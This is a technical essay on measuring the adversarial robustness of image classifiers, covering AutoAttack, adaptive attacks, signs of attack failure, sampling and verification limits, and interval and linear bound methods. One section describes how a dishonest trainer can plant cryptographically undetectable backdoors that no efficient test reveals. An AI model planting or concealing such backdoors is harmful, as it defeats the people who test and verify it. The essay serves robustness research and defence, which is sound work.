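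The accuracy at which a network levels off as an attack takes more steps can overstate its robustness, because a different attack may lower it further. *ME-Net* (2019) increased the number of steps from 7 to 1,000 against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and against its own defence, which reconstructs each image by matrix estimation before classifying it. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%, with almost all of the fall in the first 40 steps. The accuracy of the best version of the defence fell from 68.2% to 52.8% and had also nearly levelled off, but the following year another group circumvented the defence with a different attack.

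### AutoAttack

Until about 2020, most people who proposed a defence also chose and tuned the attack that tested it, and had little incentive to tune it well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed suite with nothing to tune. AutoAttack has four parts:

- **APGD on cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
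- **APGD on a targeted ratio of score differences.** It aims at one wrong class at a time, up to nine of them.
- **FAB.** This attack comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change fits inside the ball.
- **Square Attack.** It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients at all. It may query the network 5,000 times per image.

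The gradient-based parts take 100 steps per run. Much of the improvement over PGD comes from the loss. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy and 54.00% under APGD on the same loss. Switching APGD to the ratio loss lowered accuracy to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein then re-tested 49 published networks. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. In seven of nine further tests, on defences that use randomness, accuracy dropped by more than 10 points.

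The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at a radius of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (released 2017 network) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| PGD training with early stopping | 85.34 | 58.0 | 53.42 |
| One-step training with a random start | 83.34 | 46.06 | 43.21 |
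| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 58.6 | 29.35 |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |

The first four lost between three and five points. This is the best evidence in favour of adversarial training, because AutoAttack includes losses and search methods that those networks had never trained against, yet it found few errors that PGD had missed. The strongest networks in the re-test were trained with variations on PGD, and several defences that had been reported to beat the 2017 network turned out to be much weaker.

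But the defenses in the next three rows are also called adversarial training, and they lost 24 to 32 points, so the name doesn't guarantee robustness. APGD on cross-entropy left the interpolation network with 71.40% accuracy, more than originally reported, while APGD on the targeted ratio left it with 37.54%. The network had become hard to attack through cross-entropy. An evaluator who used only that loss would have put its accuracy at 1.9 times the true figure or more, no matter how long they ran the attack.

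Different attacks in AutoAttack fail on different networks. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer, so a tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that this network had classified correctly. The targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and the two together to 18.50%.

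Square Attack was also the strongest part against most of the MNIST networks, including the PGD-trained one, where it left 88.56%. PGD with 50 restarts of 100 steps evaluates the network about as many times and left 89.62%. A random search should not beat a gradient search of the same length, so this network probably has mild gradient masking. (The network that did best on MNIST, with 93.96%, came from training for certificates rather than from plain adversarial training.)

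A later automatic attack found little that AutoAttack had missed. The method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) learns good starting directions from its own successes and stops early on images that look hard to break. It lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 defended networks tested, but by only 0.1 points on average. It used roughly a tenth as many forward passes.

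### Attacks built for one defence

A defence can contain something that a fixed suite was not designed for. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after studying the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they took from leading conferences. Almost all the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, and the share of defence papers that included them had risen from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But the inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to fit the new one.

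The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues kept as close as they could to plain gradient descent and put their effort into the loss. Many of the original losses were inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect optimiser could reach the highest loss without causing an error. Two older techniques dealt with many of the other obstacles:

- If part of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it as normal in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For a step that merely cleans up the image, the approximation can be as crude as pretending that the step does nothing.
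- If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

They also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component weakens the attack during training, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. ME-Net is one of their three examples.

Their main conclusion was that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so nobody can automate adaptive evaluation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, partly allows for this by also recording the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a component to an adversarially trained network. The figures are accuracies under attack, in percent.

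| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under other attacks each modified network was less robust than the one it was built from. For MeanSparse, the adaptive attack was just APGD with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For the Neural ODE block, it was enough to attack the original network and transfer the perturbations. AutoAttack's 0.1-point margin of error in the previous comparison therefore applies to ordinary networks and is a much less reliable guide for networks with unusual components. The same problem occurs at the low end of the leaderboard, where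 a longer attack reduced K-Winners-Take-All's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can at least check whether the attack worked properly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six measurements for detecting the common ways attacks fail.

| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The input gradient is zero or missing | Some component blocks it | Approximate that component in the backward pass |
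| The loss jumps about within a tiny distance of the image | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| The attack passed through an error but returned a later, harmless point | A programming mistake | Return the most damaging point |
| The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Too few steps, or a bad step size | Change either |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | It ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
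| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck | Change the loss |

The third fault was present in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. The sixth sign is that the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry, so errors certainly exist. If the search cannot find one, its failure inside the ball is very little evidence of robustness.

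Pintor and colleagues applied this method to defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 test images for each. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains the network to be extremely confident, triggered the first and sixth signs. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. The accuracy of an ensemble originally tested with only ten steps of PGD fell from 48% to 0% when the number of steps was raised to a hundred. K-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9%, and some signs still remained. An adversarially trained network triggered none of the signs, and its accuracy stayed at 48%.

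Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer robust networks, most of them from RobustBench. Every one triggered the sixth sign, usually on two to five of the ten images checked, so they called these evaluations unreliable. That seems fair as a warning but not as evidence of hidden errors, since the networks that were also tested with the 2022 automatic attack lost only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. They acknowledge that the absence of signs doesn't prove an evaluation reliable either, and compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that none are left.

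Durgule concluded that the loss curve along an attack's path does not measure robustness, after comparing two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their loss curves were similar, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points.

The conclusion is probably right, but this comparison does little to support it. He recorded those curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect the curves to be similar. The step at which an image first fails separated the networks better, which is also unsurprising because the share of images that never fail is roughly the attacked accuracy. The gradient measurements are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients agreed closely in the network trained at ε = 0.1 (an average cosine of 0.76) and poorly in the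 one trained at ε = 0.2 (0.20), yet the second network was more robust. Smooth gradients make an attack easier to analyse but aren't a sign of robustness.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, judged by the lowest accuracy anyone has found under attack, has 73.71% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. The 2017 network has 44.04% accuracy at the same ε. Most of the top entries still use some form of adversarial training, and much of the improvement has come from larger networks and more training images.

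The extra images are usually synthetic, produced by a generative model. The next table compares two network sizes by their lowest known accuracies under attack, in percent. In names like WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

| Synthetic training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021) | 60.73 | 64.20 |
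| 100 million (2021) | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| 20 million and 50 million, from a better generator (2023) | 67.31 | 70.69 |

The larger network scores about three points higher in every row. Using a hundred times as many images adds two or three points, and switching to a smaller set of better images adds about four more. These are rough estimates because the recipes also differ in other ways. Network size helps much less without the extra images. In a 2020 project that used only the original training set, the larger network reached 57.14%, barely above the 56.82% of one with half as many layers.

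The leading network has 94 layers and trained on 300 million synthetic images. Brian Bartoldson and his co-workers, who built it in 2024, also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size, data and computation. They predicted slow further gains, then a plateau at about 90%. In a small experiment, people shown the attacked images that had fooled the network also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class. If that is correct, the usual ball is slightly too large for pictures this small, and a network could get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that people would reject. The fit extrapolates a long way from 74%, though, so I would not rely on the exact value of the plateau.

 

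No later entry on the leaderboard has beaten the 2024 network once adaptive attacks are counted. That may reflect a lack of new entries more than a lack of progress in the field, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024. For ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, the best network has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had measured 27.6% for a 2019 network, on a sample of 1,000 images. The 62.12% is another MeanSparse result and is probably slightly too high, since adaptive attacks lowered the figures for the CIFAR-10 versions.

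Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. He compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a similar design where no exact match existed. The networks robust to ℓ∞ attacks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The best of them lose less than these averages, but none matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

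### Larger radii and other norms

All of these scores apply to the ball that the network trained on. A smaller ball lies inside it, so robustness carries over to smaller radii. The training objective does not cover larger radii, and Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply soon after ε passed the training value of 0.3.

Accuracy under attack can drop steeply beyond the training radius, as it did in one of Durgule's networks. The network trained at ε = 0.1 had 72.98% accuracy at that radius and 8.35% at twice the radius. The one trained at ε = 0.2 had 68.24% at 0.2 and 75.26% at 0.1, so it was more accurate than the first network even at 0.1. Its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. In this small example, training with too large a radius reduced accuracy much less than training with too small a one.

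A network that is robust throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is also robust throughout the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because the ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. But the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Training on attacks within the ℓ∞ ball does not cover such changes, so any resistance to them is a by-product.

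A network trained against attacks in one norm is sometimes quite robust in another. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network stayed quite accurate under ℓ2 attacks up to a radius of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white and to confuse some people. But they measured this with PGD alone, and on MNIST a random search later proved stronger than PGD against a network trained in the same way, so the true ℓ2 robustness may be considerably lower. The study that introduced FAB also attacked an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Under ℓ1 attacks, accuracy at a given radius varied widely from one attack to another, so a single attack is an especially poor guide to robustness in a norm that the network did not train on.

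## Why surviving the attacks tried does not cover the ball

A network is robust at an image only if every allowed change to the image is harmless. One successful attack therefore proves that the network is not robust there, and anyone can check this by running the network on the attacked image. A failed attack shows only that the changes it tried are harmless.

To get from "no visited point is an error" to "no point is an error", we need to know something about how the network behaves between the visited points. For a linear classifier we do know, because a formula gives the worst change, and testing that one point settles the matter. For a deep network, the results of the attack are never enough on their own. Take any trained network with margin m(x), run an attack that finds nothing, and pick an image z in the ball that the attack did not visit. Now change the margin to

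$$m(x) - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r - \sum_i |x_i - z_i|\Big),$$

with r smaller than the distance from z to the nearest visited point. The subtracted term is zero except very close to z, so every score and gradient that the attack computed stays the same. But if c is large enough, the new network misclassifies z. Running the attack again with the same random numbers would follow the same path and again find nothing.

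The new network is not much bigger than the old one. Since |t| equals ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the extra term needs two hidden units per input value and one more to combine them, or 6,145 units for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack's results are equally consistent with both networks, although the old one may be robust and the new one certainly is not.

### Counting and covering

The ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to about 10^3780 images with 8-bit colour values, while twenty runs of ten PGD steps visit about 200 points. Even the previous section's evaluation, with 36,000 gradient steps per image, visits effectively none of the ball.

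The number of images in the ball is weaker evidence than it seems, since a linear classifier has just as many in its ball and needs only one test. The number of tests needed depends on how much of the ball each test covers. Suppose we know that the margin changes by at most C per unit of ℓ∞ distance. The smallest such C is called the Lipschitz constant. A tested point with margin m then rules out errors at every point closer than m/C.

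Say that this distance is half the radius of the ball. Each test then covers a cube half as wide as the ball in all 3,072 directions, which is 1/2^3,072 of its volume. Covering the ball takes at least 2^3,072 tests, a number with 925 digits. (A colour value that is already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction and adds no factor of two, so images with many such values need fewer.)

A smoother network barely helps unless each test covers the ball's full radius, in which case a single test at the centre is enough. If each test covers a cube with 99% of that radius, the cube is slightly narrower than the ball and can contain at most one of the ball's corners. The ball has 2^3,072 corners, so covering them all takes at least that many tests. Even if we settle for covering most of the volume, each cube holds only about 4 parts in 10^14 of it.

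We also have to know C. Raghunathan and colleagues write the relevant inequality as

$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \varepsilon \max_{\tilde{x}} \lVert\nabla m(\tilde{x})\rVert_1,$$

where the maximum is over every point x̃ in the ball and the norm adds up the absolute slopes. An attack measures the slopes only at the points it visits, and the steepest slope may be somewhere else, so we have replaced one maximum over the ball with another. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two, it is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. An upper limit is easy to get by multiplying together a number for each layer, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU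 Networks*, describe that limit as usually too loose to be useful.

### A network with a hidden error

A network with three hidden units shows how an attack can miss an error. Let there be one input value, with the original input at 0 and a radius of 1, and define

$$b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.85) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.95), \qquad m(x) = 1 - 40\,b(x).$$

Up to x = 0.85, all three units are inactive and b is zero. Then b rises to 0.05 at x = 0.9, falls back to zero at x = 0.95 and stays there. The margin is therefore 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95. It is negative between 0.875 and 0.925, reaching −1 at x = 0.9.

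The gradient is zero on 95% of the interval from −1 to 1. FGSM starts at 0, where the gradient is zero, so it does not move. PGD with a random start moves only if it starts between 0.85 and 0.95, which happens 5% of the time. From there, steps of at most 0.05 lead to the error, so twenty starts find it with probability 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. With steps of a quarter of the radius, the proportion that Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10, an attack starting at 0.86 jumps over the error and gets stuck on the far side, and the chance per start falls to 2.5%.

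Training also rarely fixes the error, because an update at any point below 0.85 leaves the three units unchanged, and those points make up 92.5% of the interval.

With ten input values the error becomes practically impossible to find this way. Take

$$m(x) = 1 - 40\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{10} b(x_i) - 0.45\Big).$$

Each b is at most 0.05, so the sum can exceed 0.45 only if all ten values lie between 0.85 and 0.95. When all ten are 0.9, the margin is −1. The chance that a random start puts all ten in that range is 0.05^10, just below 10^−13. Most starts in that range still fail, because the ten values' combined distance from 0.9 must also be small enough. The probability of starting where there is any slope is about 3 × 10^−20. At a billion starts per second, finding such a start would take more than a thousand years on average.

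The covering argument gives a similar result. In the one-value network the steepest slope is 40, so a test with margin 1 rules out errors within 0.025 of the tested input, and forty such tests, evenly spaced, cover the interval. In the ten-value network the absolute slopes add up to 400, so an evenly spaced grid needs 400^10 tests, or about 10^26.

Surviving an attack is evidence of robustness to the extent that the attack would have found an error if there were one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we receive the one-value network or a harmless one whose margin is always 1. If twenty PGD starts fail, the probability that we have the one-value network drops from 50% to about 26%. If we use the ten-value network in place of the one-value network, the same twenty failures leave the probability at 50%, to about eighteen decimal places. We could calculate how likely the attack was to find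 the error in these examples only because we knew where the error was.

The ten-value network has just 31 hidden units, so anyone who reads its weights can see the error at 0.9. The attack uses those weights only to compute scores and slopes at single points, while a verifier works from the weights directly.

I built this network by hand, and training may rarely produce anything like it. But the exact solvers described earlier found errors that gradient attacks had missed, though very few on one of the networks. Those networks were small, and nobody has exact results for large ones.

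Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give some reason to doubt that large networks behave sensibly on untested images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas photographs of a single class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the images found this way tended to vary in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even the best network assigned far more images to a class than a person would. These results concern the space of all images rather than the small ball around a photograph, so they are only weak evidence about hidden errors in the ball.

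### What random sampling proves

Random sampling can bound the share of the ball that causes errors, but it can't guarantee that no point does. Suppose a share p of the ball causes errors, and we test n points drawn independently and uniformly from it. The chance of seeing no error is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So if n draws produce no error, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

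A million random draws without an error thus limit the failing share to about three in a million. In the CIFAR-10 ball, this still allows some 10^3774 images that cause errors. The ten-value network would also pass the test, and the limit would be correct, since its failing share is about 3 × 10^−23, but the limit would not establish whether an error exists.

The same rule applies to restarts of an attack. If PGD fails from n random starts, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed from at most about 3/n of the ball. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 restarts, so at the same confidence level, PGD would reach any much higher peaks from at most about 0.003% of starting points.

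The min-max objective averages over images, and for each image it takes the maximum loss over the perturbation ball. Sampling works well for the average, since ten thousand random test images give average accuracy to within about one percentage point, however many images exist. It works badly for the maximum, because a single point in the ball can determine the maximum without noticeably affecting an average.

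In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), the failing share itself is the measure of robustness. Because that share is often tiny, the paper estimates it in stages, with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random points and keep the tenth that come closest to causing an error.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy about at random without letting it fall back below the level reached.
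3. Repeat until some points are errors, and multiply together the fractions kept at each stage.

Six stages that each keep a tenth, for example, mean that about one point in a million causes an error.

Webb and colleagues tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. A formal verifier had already checked 500 properties of the network and found that 172 could be violated. Plain random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no violation for eight of those 172. The staged method found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes.

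The method needs margins that shrink gradually toward an error, though. In the ten-value network, nearly every point has a margin of exactly 1, so no tenth of the points has smaller margins than the rest. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that occupy a tiny part of the ball, or no volume at all, and recommend it for inputs that arise by chance rather than from an adversary. That seems right, because if a camera adds random noise, we want to know what share of inputs fail, and that share can be negligible even when an attacker could find an error.

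### Why no fast method settles every case

A verifier uses the weights directly, so it avoids the limits of sampling. But unless P = NP, no verifier can be both always right and always fast. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A, or not B, or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all.

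Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a version of the translation that is short enough to check by hand. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each clause, let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the values of its three parts, with x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation, and let four hidden units compute

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\ell_j-\tfrac12\big) \;-\; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\tfrac13\Big).$$

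If k of the three parts are true, the first term is k/3. The second term subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, so a satisfied clause always contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 cannot give a higher total than inputs of 0 or 1, because rounding each input to the nearer of the two values never lowers the total.

Let the margin be c/3 − 1/6 minus the total over all c clauses, and let the ball have centre ½ and radius ½ in every input. If some choice satisfies every clause, the margin at that choice is −1/6. If no choice does, the margin is at least 1/6 throughout the ball. Deciding whether this network is robust is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

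*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the first proofs and showed that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. Proving that there is *no* error is the complementary problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several forms of it are coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust, but there may be no comparably short proof that a robust network is robust. If there always were one, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

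Even approximating r₀, the size of the smallest change that causes an error, can be hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a safe radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of r₀ for every network with n neurons, when changes are measured in the ℓ1 norm. With 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9, though this is only an illustration because the result describes what happens as networks grow.

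These results all concern the worst case over all networks. They don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that a hard-to-verify network has errors. Katz and his co-authors proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases could in principle produce 2^300 cases, about 10^90, but in practice their solver, Reluplex, could ignore most of the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. For small networks, Weng's group computed safe radii within a factor of two or three of the exact answer, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

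Soltanalian showed that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the hard cases stay hard after a small random error is added to every weight. Their hardness therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which real training might never produce. He notes that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard, and I know of no theorem that does.

### When the trainer is the adversary

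Testing can fail in a stronger sense when the trainer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, but which no efficient test can tell apart from an honestly trained one. The trainer keeps a secret key that makes the adversarial examples easy to compute.

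They give two kinds of construction. One works for any classifier, but hides the backdoor only from people who can run the classifier but not inspect how it works. The other stays undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained.

Suppose that an honest training method of this second kind always gave perfectly robust networks. A sound verifier must not certify the backdoored copies. If it is also efficient, it cannot distinguish the copies from the originals, so it must also fail to certify nearly all of the originals. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. For some training methods, useful certificates cannot exist even if every honestly trained network is robust. A sound certificate for a particular network is still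 a proof.

This has little direct bearing on a network that its owner trained honestly, because ordinary adversarial examples can be found without a key, unlike the planted ones. But the result does show that testing may never reveal whether a network is robust, however extensive the testing or clever the tester.

### If attackers have the same limits

A good reply is that attackers cannot search the whole ball either. If only one random start in 10^20 would reach an error, attackers are as unlikely to find it as the evaluator is, and it will not come up by accident. If real attackers rely on gradient search, then a network that withstands the best gradient search is secure in practice, whether or not its ball contains an error. This argument underlies the comparison with cryptography that Mądry and colleagues made in 2017.

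Limits on an attacker's computing power can protect a classifier in principle. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks for which a classifier resists every polynomial-time attacker but not one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, each input carries a digital signature, a short code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Adversarial examples exist, but an attacker must forge a signature to present one. In a second version, the classifier cannot reject inputs, and its error rate is almost zero against limited attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

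Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for a natural task such as recognising images. They also prove, as a converse, that a classifier can be safer against limited attackers than against unlimited ones only if some problems in NP are hard on average, not just in the worst case. Nobody has shown that attacking an adversarially trained image classifier is hard on average.

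The analogy with cryptography is weakest in the evidence for security. A modern cipher often comes with a proof that breaking it would solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The evidence for adversarial training is that the attacks tried so far have failed, and some of that evidence was overturned when attackers maximised a different loss. Computational limits can also work against the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but a broad class of learning algorithms cannot find it efficiently.

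Still, the reply is sound when attackers have no better search methods than the evaluator and no more computing time per image. It is even stronger if they don't have the model's weights, or if failed attempts carry a penalty, as when a service blocks accounts that send many near-identical images. An operator who can retrain the model when a new attack appears is less vulnerable to better methods developed later.

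These conditions often fail. An evaluator who runs 2,000 gradient steps on each of 10,000 test images uses 20 million steps in total, and an attacker who cares about a single image can use all 20 million on that one. If the attacker can also choose which image to attack, the most fragile image matters more than the average. Attackers also don't have to use gradients. Random search did better than PGD on the MNIST network that Mądry's group released, and an attacker can run an exact solver on a small enough network. Once a network's weights are public, attackers can also use any attack invented later.

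## Computing a bound over the whole ball, and training on it

An attack evaluates the network at individual points, while a verifier works with whole sets of inputs and computes a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point in the ball. If the bound is positive, no allowed change causes an error, and the image counts towards certified accuracy. If it is zero or negative, the bound may just be too loose, so the image stays undecided unless the verifier also finds an actual error.

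A small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It has one input value x between −1 and 1, and the same three hidden units as the network with a hidden error in the previous section:

$$b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.85) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.95), \qquad m(x) = 1 - 10\,b(x).$$

The only change is that the factor is now 10 instead of 40. The maximum of b is 0.05, at x = 0.9, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and this network has no error, which the verifier must prove.

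### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. The first hidden unit receives x − 0.85, which lies between −1.85 and 0.15, so after the ReLU its output lies between 0 and 0.15. Likewise, the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1 and the third's between 0 and 0.05. To get an upper limit on b, IBP takes the largest outputs of the units that raise b and the smallest output of the unit that lowers it: 0.15 − 2 × 0 + 0.05 = 0.20. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 10 × 0.20 = −1.

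This limit is valid but loose. The first unit outputs 0.15 only at x = 1, where the second unit outputs 0.1, not 0. Each range is exact by itself, but IBP does not account for all three units depending on the same x. In a deep network, each layer also starts from ranges that are already too wide, and *CTBENCH* notes that the error grows exponentially with depth.

The advantage of IBP is its low cost. If a layer has weights W and offsets d, and its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, then its weighted sums have

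$$c' = Wc + d, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Bounding the outputs over the entire ball takes about as much work as running the network on two images.

### Linear relaxations

A tighter method bounds each unit with lines instead of fixed numbers, so that the bounds still depend on x. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the graph of the ReLU. A linear relaxation lets the output y be anything in the triangle between that line and the graph:

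$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle contains every true output, so any bound that holds for the triangles also holds for the network. All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can quickly find the worst case over the triangles.

In the example, the first output is now at most 0.075(x + 1), the third is at most 0.025(x + 1), and the second is at least 0 and at least x − 0.9. The largest b these constraints allow is 0.19, at x = 0.9, so the margin is at least −0.9, barely better than −1. The triangles are loose because the input ranges are wide. At x = 0.9, the first unit outputs 0.05, but its triangle allows up to 0.1425.

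For larger networks, verifiers usually skip the linear program. They bound each unit with one line above and one below, then substitute these lines backwards through the layers until they have a linear function of the input that lies below the margin. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below a ReLU. In the example, a slope of 0 for the second unit gives a bound of −1 again, and a slope of 0.05 gives −0.9. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which both Melis and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use, searches for good slopes with gradient steps. Like an attack, this search can stop at a poor local optimum, but every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only leave a true claim unproved.

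Semidefinite relaxations are tighter still. The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. These conditions are exact, but the last one multiplies unknowns together. A semidefinite program treats such products as new variables and constrains the matrix that holds them. This preserves relations between units that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma et al., 2026) reports that on one MNIST network with 500 hidden units, at ε = 0.1, a linear method certified 42% of the images tested and a semidefinite method certified 88%. PGD broke 10%, so between 88% and 90% of the images were truly robust, and the linear method certified fewer than half of the robust ones.

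The semidefinite method took about five and a half hours per image. Maleki and colleagues reduced this to just over three hours by running the linear method first and using the semidefinite method only on images the linear method couldn't verify. This loses no guarantees, because a proof from any sound verifier is enough to verify an image.

### Exact methods

A ReLU whose input range does not include zero needs no relaxation, because it either always outputs zero or always passes its input through. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. All the looseness of the triangles comes from unstable units, whose inputs can have either sign, and exact methods remove it by treating the two cases separately.

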